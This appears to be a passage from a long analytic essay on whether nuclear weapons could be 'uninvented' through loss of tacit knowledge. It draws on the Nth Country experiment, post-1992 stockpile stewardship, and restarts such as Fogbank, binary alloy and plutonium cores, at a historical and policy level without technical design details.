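One experiment from the 1960s looks like direct evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. American officials were worried about which country, the "Nth", would get the bomb next. In spring 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified government records, has published what the government has released about the project.

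The physicists had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a facial expression might give the physicists a hint. Livermore allowed a year, but the part-time work took about three. In April 1967 the team had a final design ready for a "hypothetical test". After they had briefed officials around the country, a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of about the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

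Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the obstacle for a country seeking nuclear weapons is nuclear material, not know-how. The experiment supports this for design. Experienced designers had told MacKenzie and Spinardi that training took five to ten years, yet three newcomers produced a credible design for a simple weapon in three years. This result is partly compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since they had already mentioned reports of undergraduates drafting roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. But their claim covers design as well as production, and the experiment weakens it for simple weapons.

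The experiment did not test production, because nobody built the device. The physicists reportedly described the parts in enough detail for a machine shop to make them. A cost estimate attached to their report assumed that the country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops, with several hundred staff to produce the plutonium. The Soviet and British teams had found this practical work the hardest part, even with a description of a working bomb.

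The three physicists also had help that a country starting again after a long hiatus would lack. According to Nautilus, they sent written descriptions of the tests they wanted, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the results and sent them back. Designers also judged the finished work. After two generations without weapons work, nobody with the designers' tacit knowledge would be left to do either.

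James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the final report, said that the three physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. He also rejected the popular idea that the secret of the bomb could be passed on in a few sheets of paper. He thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

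The government still withholds the report's main conclusions. According to one released passage, the physicists considered their atomic design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. This fits poorly with the idea that hydrogen bombs depend less on unwritten skill.

### What a country could fall back on

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves gave three reasons not to exaggerate how much a country would have to reinvent, even after a long break.

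The simplest objection is that everybody would know the weapons had once worked. During the war most French, German and Soviet physicists doubted that a bomb was practicable, and their governments held back. After Hiroshima the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Scientists in later programmes also learned from the American success which approaches were worth pursuing, so the Soviet team could concentrate on one nuclear material at first instead of producing two at once. Dobson believed his team's main advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. The premise that recovery need not be easier than invention therefore applies only to the skill itself. The whole project would be easier, because nobody would waste years on approaches known to fail or wonder whether to begin.

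Countries could also find relevant skill outside weapons programmes. Engineers in the nuclear power industry handle similar materials and make similar calculations, and specialists in conventional weapons, mining and metalworking use explosives precisely. Carrigan found that countries that succeeded almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad in civilian nuclear laboratories. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These countries almost never recruited foreign weapons experts, and the mass departure of Soviet weapons scientists that Western governments feared after 1991 did not happen. If civilian nuclear power continued through the hiatus, much of the necessary skill would survive in people who had never worked on a weapon, which weakens the uninvention argument considerably.

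Finally, a country might manage with a crude weapon and skip most of the development work. Every well-documented programme treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal, and nuclear material was so expensive that it made sense to spend heavily on making sure the first test worked. In the 1970s the former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor argued that a small group could make a crude weapon if it obtained the material. He later co-authored an analysis that gave more weight to the range of expertise such a group would need and the problems even experienced people would face. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out the possibility. They thought South Africa had taken short cuts of this kind to some extent.

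With these qualifications, the argument is mainly about delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They expected that rebuilding an arsenal after a long hiatus would take considerable effort, even for a country that had kept detailed records. The evidence supports this but has an important gap, because all the cases involve newcomers. No country has yet lost the ability to make nuclear weapons and then tried to recover it. A country with its own complete archive would be better informed than the Soviet Union was in 1945. It might be in much the same position as Livermore in 1952, but without a rival laboratory full of experienced designers.

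### Uninvention by choice and by accident

MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish deliberate uninvention, in which governments set out to abandon nuclear weapons permanently, from accidental uninvention, in which they keep the weapons but lose much of the skill needed to make them.

Deliberately uninventing nuclear weapons would take more than the loss of skill. Governments would have to control nuclear material much more tightly, because a country that could buy it would avoid the slowest and most visible part of the work. They would also have to stop wanting the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky that countries give up the bomb only if they believe they are safer without it. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they wrote that the problems of permanent disarmament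 were ultimately political. Ritchie (2023) took a similar view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part.

The loss of skills would help such an agreement last. If rebuilding took years and a large staff, other countries would have time to notice and respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined this happening in a world of open borders and capable intelligence agencies, particularly if the rebuilding country had to produce new nuclear material. They add that American intelligence had been able to follow even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail.

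Accidental uninvention could happen without any agreement, and in the mid-1990s it looked likely. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing, and parts of the American and former Soviet production systems had closed or become dangerous. The laboratories would probably be left looking after old weapons while the people who had designed and tested them retired and died. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons, and the record of the meeting shows no objection.

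Tests had also provided a check on designers' judgement, because they rarely left any doubt about whether a weapon had failed, even when designers disagreed about why. Without tests, designers would have to rely on computer codes and one another's opinions. Older staff remembered colleagues growing overconfident in their calculations during the 1958 to 1961 pause in testing. Replacement parts would raise the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether a part made by different people from a different batch of material is close enough to the original.

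A senior figure at Los Alamos imagined inspectors finding, twenty years later, that a stored weapon looked different. They would call the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe and would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim to know whether the inspectors could rely on the answer, and thought the doubt would grow once more than a generation had passed.

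## What happened to weapons designers' skill after testing stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi made their forecast three years after the last American nuclear test. The laboratories have now gone thirty-four years without one, perhaps half of the two generations in the forecast. This period tests only a mild version of their argument, because the laboratories kept maintaining weapons and hiring physicists. But it is the best available evidence of what happens to designers' judgement when they can no longer check it with a nuclear test.

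### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing once before, from late 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed and the United States followed within weeks. Designers who remembered that moratorium told MacKenzie and Spinardi that experienced colleagues left during those years, and that the people who stayed trusted their computer models more and more. A later test showed a serious error.

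Designers corrected their codes against tests that mostly gave them the combined result of everything that had happened in a tiny fraction of a second, and several different models could account for the same result. One designer said that a model might look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, and that nobody knew beforehand which were which. People who had watched predictions fail had some sense of when to distrust a model, while a newcomer who had only seen the code match old data had much less. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* (2015), written for the Institute for Advanced Study, Hugh Gusterson recalls a senior designer who compared a novice relying on a code to a drunk driver who is sure he is driving well.

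The story of the moratorium should be discounted like the designers' other testimony, because it supported their case against a test ban. Three years was also too short for anyone to forget much. If the story is right, the designers mainly lost their sense of how far to trust themselves, and a test restored it. They have had no tests to restore it since 1992.

### What replaced the tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, President Bush signed a nine-month moratorium into law that October, and President Clinton extended it until negotiators finished a test ban treaty in 1996. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

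The 1992 law allowed up to fifteen more tests. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to make the case for testing, and invited three physicists who favoured a ban to argue against them. One was Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had already told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by remaking them as they aged. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended. Their accounts differ, but they agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. Stockpile stewardship began with about $4.5 billion a year, and by 2015 it cost more than $8 billion a year.

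Within a decade, the laboratories went from insisting that they could not vouch for the weapons without tests to insisting that they could. They had built new machines in the meantime, so the change may have been sincere. But neither statement is strong evidence about designers' skill, because each matched what the laboratories needed Congress to believe at the time.

Kidder also disliked the new programme, stockpile stewardship. He had expected the country to replace old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, much as Russia went on to do. Under stewardship, the laboratories change the weapons slightly when they refurbish them. Designers judge whether the changes matter, so their judgement has to stay sound without tests. Kidder's plan would instead require people who can make the old parts again, which gets harder as suppliers go out of business and new safety rules forbid old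 ingredients.

### Knowledge between the specialties

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, took up the uninvention argument in 2007. The knowledge behind a nuclear weapon is spread across many specialties, which have to fit their work together. Sims called the unwritten skill they use to do this "transactional knowledge."

A test required extensive coordination. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who also worked at Los Alamos, describes in *Representing Time* (2002) how theoretical and experimental physicists, materials experts, machinists, technicians, and mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers worked together on a single device for anything from six months to five years. Dealing with the scratched parts that the plants reported to Livermore required the same kind of skill. Someone at the plant had to sense which marks were worth reporting, and a designer had to picture the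 part from someone else's description.

Sims thought that the knowledge was more fragile because it was spread across specialties. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected skill to vanish over generations, as its holders died, but transactional knowledge can disappear much sooner. If the machinists and chemists left for other jobs, the laboratory would have trouble turning a design into a weapon, even if every designer were alive and as sharp as ever. Better manuals within each specialty would not help much, because the missing skill lies in working with the other specialties.

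But Sims also saw old skills develop into new ones, which makes skill less fragile than the uninvention argument assumes. His example is judging aged weapons. During the Cold War the laboratories rarely had to do this, because they kept replacing old weapons with new designs, and McNamara reports that the average age of the stockpile never exceeded fifteen years. Most weapons in the stockpile are now more than thirty years old. People who have spent a career studying how plutonium, explosives and plastics age know things that designers in 1985 had no reason to learn.

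The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted on the international affairs website Foreign Policy In Focus, wrote that the stockpile stewardship programme first sought "a kind of technological cryogenics", freezing both the bombs and their makers' knowledge at 1992 levels until an emergency. But the weapons and the staff kept changing, so the laboratories studied ageing instead.

Sims concluded that uninvention within a generation or two remained plausible only if the laboratories and plants closed. The laboratories have stayed open, but Martz, a Los Alamos expert on plutonium ageing, wrote in *Without Testing* (2014) that more than half of the historic weapons complex had closed. The physicist Roy Schwitters wrote in 2018 that the government had shut its main factory for plutonium parts in 1992 and that Los Alamos had since restored only some of the factory's capabilities. If Sims is right, more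 skill should have been lost in production than in design.

### Training designers without explosions

In a 2005 essay, Gusterson distinguished three generations of American designers. The pioneers invented the weapons, and the designers of the later Cold War refined them through hundreds of tests. The recruits who came after testing ended have had to learn from simulations, smaller experiments and old data. Gusterson thought the field had begun turning inwards well before 1992, as designers put increasing effort into ever smaller improvements.

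On that account, the laboratories lost less new knowledge than they had feared when testing ended, and the greater harm was to the training of designers. Gusterson had found that Livermore used tests to judge designers as well as devices, and that the results helped settle whose opinion counted. By 2015 he thought the laboratory had found new forms of apprenticeship and new ways of ranking expert judgement.

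The National Ignition Facility, one of the new machines, is a giant laser at Livermore that compresses tiny fuel capsules until they undergo fusion. Its director had predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, meaning that a shot would release more energy than the laser put in. It did not, and according to a Department of Energy report that year, the shots were producing less energy than the codes predicted. Livermore finally reached ignition in December 2022. The codes had misled competent people, much as they reportedly did around 1960, but those people could fire the laser repeatedly and change the experiment until they got it right, which they cannot do with a warhead.

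McNamara arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and did research there for six years. She describes the old cycle of designing, building and testing as the way the laboratory trained newcomers. Several projects overlapped at any time, so somebody was always practising each step and newcomers could see all of them. When the cycle stopped, the laboratory lost both its experiments and its usual way of training people.

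The staff knew this. A physicist told McNamara over lunch that they were becoming "a bunch of relics". A senior engineer, whose office was covered with souvenirs of twenty years of tests, asked her how to save a dying culture. He worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the Nevada test site might not be able to carry out a test if somebody ordered one.

Yet in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a direct reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi, McNamara called the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers and engineers had gone by then, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons. She thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had taken too narrow a view of tacit knowledge, treating it as a technical matter and neglecting the community that carries it. The staff's shared identity and belief that deterrence mattered kept several thousand of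 them working on new ways to vouch for the weapons.

This is a good explanation of why the laboratories survived, but it is weaker evidence that the designers' skill did. A laboratory can keep its budget and sense of purpose while its designers' judgement slowly becomes less reliable, and a lack of challengers means little when hardly anyone outside could challenge it.

McNamara also mentioned a coming trial of the new methods, a replacement warhead that Congress was considering and the laboratories intended to certify without a test. An anthropologist who studied Livermore noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its proposal was a variant of a device tested in the 1980s, which suggests that the designers themselves preferred to stay close to tested designs. Congress then refused to fund the warhead, so the trial never took place.

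### Unmaking a weapons complex

Ritchie's account of disarmament starts from the point that the laboratories survived because people worked hard to keep them going. A weapons complex lasts only if politicians keep voting money for it, managers modernise its sites, and senior staff train recruits. Drawing on sociologists who study how everyday practices form and die out, Ritchie argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse as the links between the complex's materials, skills, meanings and institutions break. The loss of tacit knowledge weakens only some of those links.

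He places disarmament on a spectrum. At one end, a country dismantles its weapons but keeps the factories, the staff and even the components. Towards the other end, it gives up every means of making them, and perhaps civil nuclear power as well. He accepts that no point on the spectrum is perfectly safe, since a disarmed country could probably rebuild its weapons if it wanted them badly enough.

Ritchie uses the American weapons complex after the Cold War to illustrate how an established complex could break down. The breakdown there was only partial. Orders for new weapons stopped and factories closed, but Congress kept funding the complex and the staff still believed in the work. Like Sims, Ritchie ties the survival of skill less to how many years have passed than to whether anyone keeps the organisation together.

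### The workforce in 2026

Designers with test experience are now roughly 60 or older. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees estimated that a designer took five years to become useful, so anyone who had reached that point by the last test in 1992 had started by 1987. A physicist who started that year at 27, soon after a doctorate, is now about 66. One who started at the same age and had ten years' experience by the last test is about 71, and a recruit who arrived at 27 just in time for it is about 61. There had never been many good designers, and Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005) already presented a working thermonuclear weapons designer at Los Alamos as something of a rarity.

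A few of these people may still be working or advising. But most of the staff who now judge the weapons must have learned from colleagues who had seen tests, and must never have seen one themselves. They will train their own successors. So MacKenzie and Spinardi's second generation is already in charge, or nearly so.

The latest official figures cover federal staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration rather than weapons designers. The agency, which is the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons complex, employs relatively few people directly. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency's federal staff had peaked at 1,991 early in the 2025 financial year and had since fallen by 236, or 11.9 per cent. The agency had hired very few people for about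 a year under presidential directives, while many employees, including nuclear engineers and contract specialists, retired or resigned. Meanwhile, it took on its largest workload since the Cold War, including a modernisation programme that will cost $200 billion over two decades.

These employees mainly oversee the work. About 70,000 contractor staff do it, including the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, so the 11.9 per cent fall in federal staff does not mean the country lost the same share of its weapons skill. The cuts leave fewer people to check the contractors, with one federal employee for about every 40 contractor staff, compared with one for about every 35 at the peak. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that oversight has already suffered. Overseers also need transactional knowledge to judge which questions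 to ask a laboratory and when an answer is too neat to trust.

In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, but according to Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), later statements by senior officials did not clarify whether he meant nuclear explosions. The underground experiment in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September used chemical explosives and was intended to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

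### Lost, changed or untested

The skill most likely to have been lost is preparing and firing a full nuclear test. It depended on dozens of trades working together in the desert, and the laboratories have not done it since 1992. Some twenty years ago, an engineer who had done it was already worried about his successors. Experiments in Nevada preserve parts of the skill. The skill of assessing old weapons has changed and probably improved, because the laboratories have put decades of work and many billions of dollars into it.

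MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument centres on a designer's judgement of whether a weapon that has aged, or has new parts, will still explode as intended. This skill is much harder to assess because nobody has tested it. When Gusterson last visited Livermore, designers told him they were very confident because their experiments and codes gave consistent results and they largely agreed with one another. Their agreement is a reasonable ground for confidence if they reached their views independently. But they use many of the same codes, check them against the same archive of old tests, and learned from the same small group of older designers, so they could all be wrong together.

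Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether designers have kept their skill, because the data are secret and most of the people qualified to judge are designers themselves. The laboratories have also reversed their public position on testing once. Gusterson's colleagues at the Institute suggested to him that what matters is whether people believe the weapons work. That belief may be enough for deterrence, but it doesn't show whether designers still have the skill.

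Weapons designers would learn less from a new test than one might expect. Even when tests were routine, a correct prediction did not prove that the code that produced it was sound, and some codes gave the right answer for reasons their users could not explain. Designers would learn more from a failure, which would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the weapon or in the people who had vouched for it.

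## Remaking materials and parts that nobody had made for decades

A factory's skill is easier to check than a designer's judgement, because a new batch of material either meets its specification or fails. Sims's argument also implies that the American weapons complex lost more skill in production than in design. Several plants had to resume making a material or part after decades without producing it, and auditors followed some of these restarts closely.

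An organisation recovers an ability when it can again make something that does the same job as the original. It may copy by following the surviving instructions and examples, or it may reinvent by finding out through trial and error what they leave out. Most restarts involve some of both, and the more the new staff have to discover for themselves, the closer a restart is to reinvention.

### Fogbank

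Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, an American submarine warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76 for another 20 to 30 years of service, which required new Fogbank. The main source on what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit of the programme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of how. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had since retired or left. The production building had stopped work in the 1990s, and by 2000 only a pilot plant remained, which could make small quantities for tests. Sources disagree about when full production ended. *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* (Reichmann, 2019) reports a later GAO figure of about 25 years for the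 gap, while the agency's own dates imply a gap closer to 15.

NNSA understood the problem from the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant two years before full production so that staff would have time to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would experiment in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider developing a substitute that was easier to make.

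The new plant was due to open in March 2005, on a schedule with no room for delay. It was the first new manufacturing building at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to apply stricter safety rules, which meant installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute over these rules because construction came under a different office. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning how to make Fogbank.

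The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the funding to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did fewer experiments than planned. NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

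In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which gave Fogbank priority across the laboratories and plants, but it still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead and finished it a year later. The Navy had planned to start replacing the warheads on its submarines in April 2008, but had to wait until April 2009 and replace ageing parts in the old warheads.

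GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million of this and developing a substitute took $23 million. The remaining $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. (Some accounts add the $23 million to the $69 million, which counts it twice.)

### An ingredient nobody had noticed

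GAO did not publicly explain why the batches failed. Los Alamos did so later in 2009, in a *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article called "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which summarises the article, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a plant that met modern health and safety rules. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead turned out to need an impurity that the old material had contained, so staff revised the process until the new material was equally impure. NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

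According to the Los Alamos account, the original makers had relied on the impurity without knowing it. Outsiders can't check this because the chemistry is secret. It is plausible, since people rebuilding a process from records would normally include any ingredient listed in them. But the records were sparse, and someone at Y-12 in the 1980s may have known about the impurity and never written it down.

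If Los Alamos is right, this is an extreme case of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. Interviewing every retired worker would not have recovered the knowledge, because none of them had it. The old plant and its supplies happened to produce the right material, and the gap appeared only after a change that looked like an improvement. Experienced staff might have noticed sooner that something was wrong, but they could not have named the cause.

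So the staff began by copying the process but had to reinvent part of it. They were able to because they had a standard that the new batches failed to meet, and because warheads in the stockpile still contained the original material. Without either, they might have thought the purer Fogbank was a success.

### Whether the skill was lost or the project badly run

In August 2009, NNSA published a set of questions and answers, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), in which it denied losing the recipe for Fogbank. It said its difficulties were the sort anyone would expect when starting to produce a complex material, but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. It said the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the original.

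The Center, a Washington group that favours arms control, had already made a different argument in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009). The *Los Angeles Times* had presented the delay as a sign that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists retired. The Center replied that GAO had found mismanagement and said the agency might have avoided the delays and extra costs by carrying out its own plan. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* similarly concluded from the Los Alamos article that the agency only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis.

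Everyone in this dispute had a stake in it. The agency was defending its competence. Supporters of a replacement warhead had used Fogbank as evidence that the country could not keep remaking old materials, and the two campaign groups opposed that conclusion.

GAO's findings support much of the argument that mismanagement was to blame. The plant opened a year late and the programme finished a year late, and GAO said the two delays corresponded almost exactly. An earlier refurbishment, of the W87 missile warhead, ran more than $300 million over budget and about two years late, although it involved no lost material. GAO attributed those problems to weak management and the difficulty of restarting a production complex that had deteriorated.

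But good management would only have hidden the loss of knowledge. The agency's plan set aside two years for relearning a process that Y-12 had once run routinely, because the staff and most of the records were gone. If the plant had been ready on time and the pilot line kept busy, the team would still have had to find the impurity problem, though probably early enough to avoid delaying the warhead. The agency's claim that it never lost the recipe is true of the written process, but that process left out something the product needed.

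### Binary alloy

On 5 November 2026 NNSA cleared Y-12 to resume making another material, a metal called binary alloy that is used in the cases around essential parts of a weapon. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026), the complex had relied for two decades on a limited supply left over from earlier production. Experts from Los Alamos and Livermore evaluated the manufacturing process and the finished metal before the agency approved the restart. The department gave no cost and did not say how many people from the old production line had helped.

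GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) had warned six years earlier that supplies of depleted uranium metal were dwindling and that critical manufacturing skills had gone unused. GAO was most concerned about a uranium alloy, almost certainly the binary alloy, that Y-12 had not made for more than a decade and for which the agency had no alternative. Defense Daily's *Complicated Restart of Niobium Alloy Production at DoE* reported GAO's conclusion that weapons programmes would be delayed if Y-12 could not make the alloy within about three years, but the approval took six years.

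The old stock made this restart easier than Fogbank's. The complex could keep working while Y-12 relearned the process, and the laboratories had original metal to compare with the new. But the stock also made it possible to put off the restart for twenty years, long enough for a large part of a workforce to retire.

### Plutonium cores

Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American weapons until 1989, when safety and environmental problems stopped production. The government later decided not to reopen it. Los Alamos, which had worked with plutonium continuously since the Second World War, took over on a small scale. The laboratory made its first certified core in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped, and about thirty over the next few years before production lapsed again. In October 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced the first certified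 core for a new warhead, the W87-1.

Los Alamos had the records, the buildings and many experienced plutonium workers, so a loss of basic skill cannot be the main reason for its slow progress. Some of its methods differed from those used at Rocky Flats, and the laboratories had to satisfy themselves without a nuclear test that the differences didn't matter. Money and political support also rose and fell. Nobody has yet recovered the ability to make cores in quantity. Congress has required at least 80 a year by 2030, at Los Alamos and a second site in South Carolina, but NNSA has said it will miss the date.

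In late 2026 the agency was trying to go faster. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse it of cutting safety corners and avoiding financial oversight to do so. They also question whether the new cores are needed. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, had again found that the plutonium in existing weapons is ageing slowly and that its age does not cast doubt on their present performance. Coghlan (2026), in *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period*, says that none of the planned cores is meant to maintain the existing stockpile. The public could comment on the environmental review of the plans until 16 July, but Coghlan's fellow campaigners complained that the agency was withholding documents they needed for this.

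A large building programme also causes delays. GAO found in 2026 that NNSA had not yet set a cost and schedule for 12 major projects. Eight of them were on hold, being redesigned, facing design problems, or awaiting an estimate of what such problems would cost.

### A rocket engine with its drawings

Weapons plants kept poor records partly because secrecy discouraged copies, but the records for the F-1 rocket engine were good. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. The drawings and some complete engines survived, contrary to a popular story that NASA lost or destroyed the plans.

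In 2012 and 2013 a team of mostly young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama studied whether a modern version of the Saturn V's F-1 engine could power a new rocket. The journalist Lee Hutchinson reported for Ars Technica in 2013 that they found the drawings didn't fully describe the engines. Workers had built each one by hand and made small adjustments that they never recorded. The original designers had also developed the engine by building, testing and changing parts until it worked well enough, so the drawings showed the final design but not always the reasons for it.

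The team took apart a stored engine, scanned the parts to make computer models, and compared the models with the documents. In January 2013 they refurbished and fired one component, the gas generator that drives the engine's pumps. They learned from the hardware what the drawings had left out, somewhat like the Glasgow physicists who learned by watching Chekhov, though the team could not ask an engine questions.

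The F-1 work was a study. Nobody built a complete new engine, and NASA eventually chose other boosters. The engineers who proposed a modern F-1 planned to use fewer parts and modern manufacturing instead of copying the old engine exactly, because reproducing the hand work of the 1960s would have been slow and expensive. An organisation that only needs the old job done can often do it without recovering the old skill.

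### What the restarts cost

The cases differ too much for an average, but the table shows what each team started with and what it achieved.

| Case | Gap | What remained | Restart | Same product? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fogbank | About 15 to 25 years | Few records, almost no experienced staff, a pilot plant | About 8 years from decision to production; $69 million over budget | Yes, after a purer version failed |
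| Binary alloy | 20 years | Old metal, and two design laboratories to check the new | 6 years after GAO's warning; no published cost | Both laboratories evaluated it before approval |
| Plutonium cores | 18 years to the first certified core | Records and a laboratory still working with plutonium | Small numbers only; full production still unfinished | Certified, but made partly by different methods |
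| F-1 engine | About 40 years | Drawings and complete engines | One component fired | No new engine built |

These sums measure different things. Fogbank's $69 million excludes the cost of the new plant, and about a third of it paid for assembly workers to wait. It was roughly 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA estimated in 2009 for the whole W76 programme. The $22 million spent directly on solving the production problems was well under 1 per cent. Reviving the production of plutonium cores will cost tens of billions of dollars, but most of that will buy buildings and capacity. In the cases with figures, relearning a skill cost little compared with the rest of the work. It mattered mainly because other people could not continue their work without the product.

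These cases don't show whether regaining a skill is easier than acquiring it the first time, because there are no published figures for how long the original makers of Fogbank or the alloy took. The new materials also had to match the originals more closely than a country rebuilding an arsenal might need. NNSA cannot explode a refurbished warhead, so new materials have to match the ones in designs that passed a test. Computer models eventually gave NNSA enough confidence to develop a substitute for Fogbank, but the Navy still preferred the original. A country that could test, or that would accept a simpler weapon, could avoid such a material altogether.

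Exact copying may become impossible for reasons that have little to do with skill. *A farewell to particles* (2023), a physicist's essay, argues that nobody can reproduce nuclear weapons made half a century ago because nobody can use the technologies of the time. Fogbank supports a milder version of this claim. Y-12 had to build a new plant to meet modern safety rules, and the product changed with it.

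All the weapons cases had a large advantage over the long hiatus that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined, because the laboratories and some of the plants kept working even when several products had lapsed in overlapping periods. Y-12 still employed people who handled difficult materials, and Los Alamos could still tell good Fogbank from bad. After two generations without any weapons work, a country would have to rebuild the organisation as well as relearn each product, and might have nobody who could tell whether it had got them right.

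### Recoveries that failed or never began

Published cases probably make recovery look more reliable than it is. Los Alamos published "Lost Knowledge Regained" after it had succeeded, but an organisation that gives up on an old process has much less reason to publish, and in weapons work it can usually keep the failure secret. People also tend to choose skills that they need badly and think they can recover.

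GAO's 2009 report describes one abandoned attempt that is far less famous than Fogbank. NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb and had planned to reuse a plastic that it no longer manufactured. Tests showed that the old plastic did not work properly under certain conditions, so the agency tried to develop a better one. The effort added $11 million to the cost, but the agency could not make a material that both kept its shape and performed under all the required conditions.

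NNSA had been testing against a military requirement from the 1960s, and the command responsible for the requirement decided it was no longer necessary. That made the old plastic acceptable, and NNSA salvaged enough of it from other B61s it was taking apart. The government had meanwhile cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. These changes let NNSA meet its schedule, but each bomb cost almost twice as much as planned. NNSA never had to find out whether it could make the old plastic again, so the case appears in no list of lost or recovered technologies.

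Other restarts were unfinished when auditors described them. Reichmann reports that GAO found in 2019 that staff had documented some recipes for the weapons' explosives poorly or had rarely practised them. Pantex had estimated that it needed 211 full-time staff for this work and had 172. In 2020, a GAO official told Congress that future weapons would need explosives that the nuclear weapons agency had not made at scale since 1993.

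Audit reports are biased towards troubled programmes, because Congress tends to ask auditors about those that are late or over budget. A plant that restarts an old process smoothly may leave no record except an internal memo. Binary alloy is the closest of these cases to an ordinary success, and the public evidence for its restart is a short press release. If Y-12 had failed to meet the standard this year, the department would have had no achievement to announce, and the complex could have kept using its old stock.

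## How fast people and organisations lose unused skill

Nobody tracked Y-12's ability to make Fogbank between the end of production and the attempt to restart it, so the rate of loss is unknown. Economists have estimated such rates for shipyards and aircraft plants, where firms recorded how many hours each ship or plane took. Psychologists have done the same for people who learn a task and come back to it months later. The estimates range from losing a quarter of an organisation's experience every month to losing almost nothing.

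### Decay, departures and obsolescence

An organisation may get worse at a job because its people are out of practice, which is called skill decay. It may also get worse because beginners have replaced experienced staff, even if nobody who stayed has forgotten anything. Or the job may have changed, so that people remember their old skills but have little use for them.

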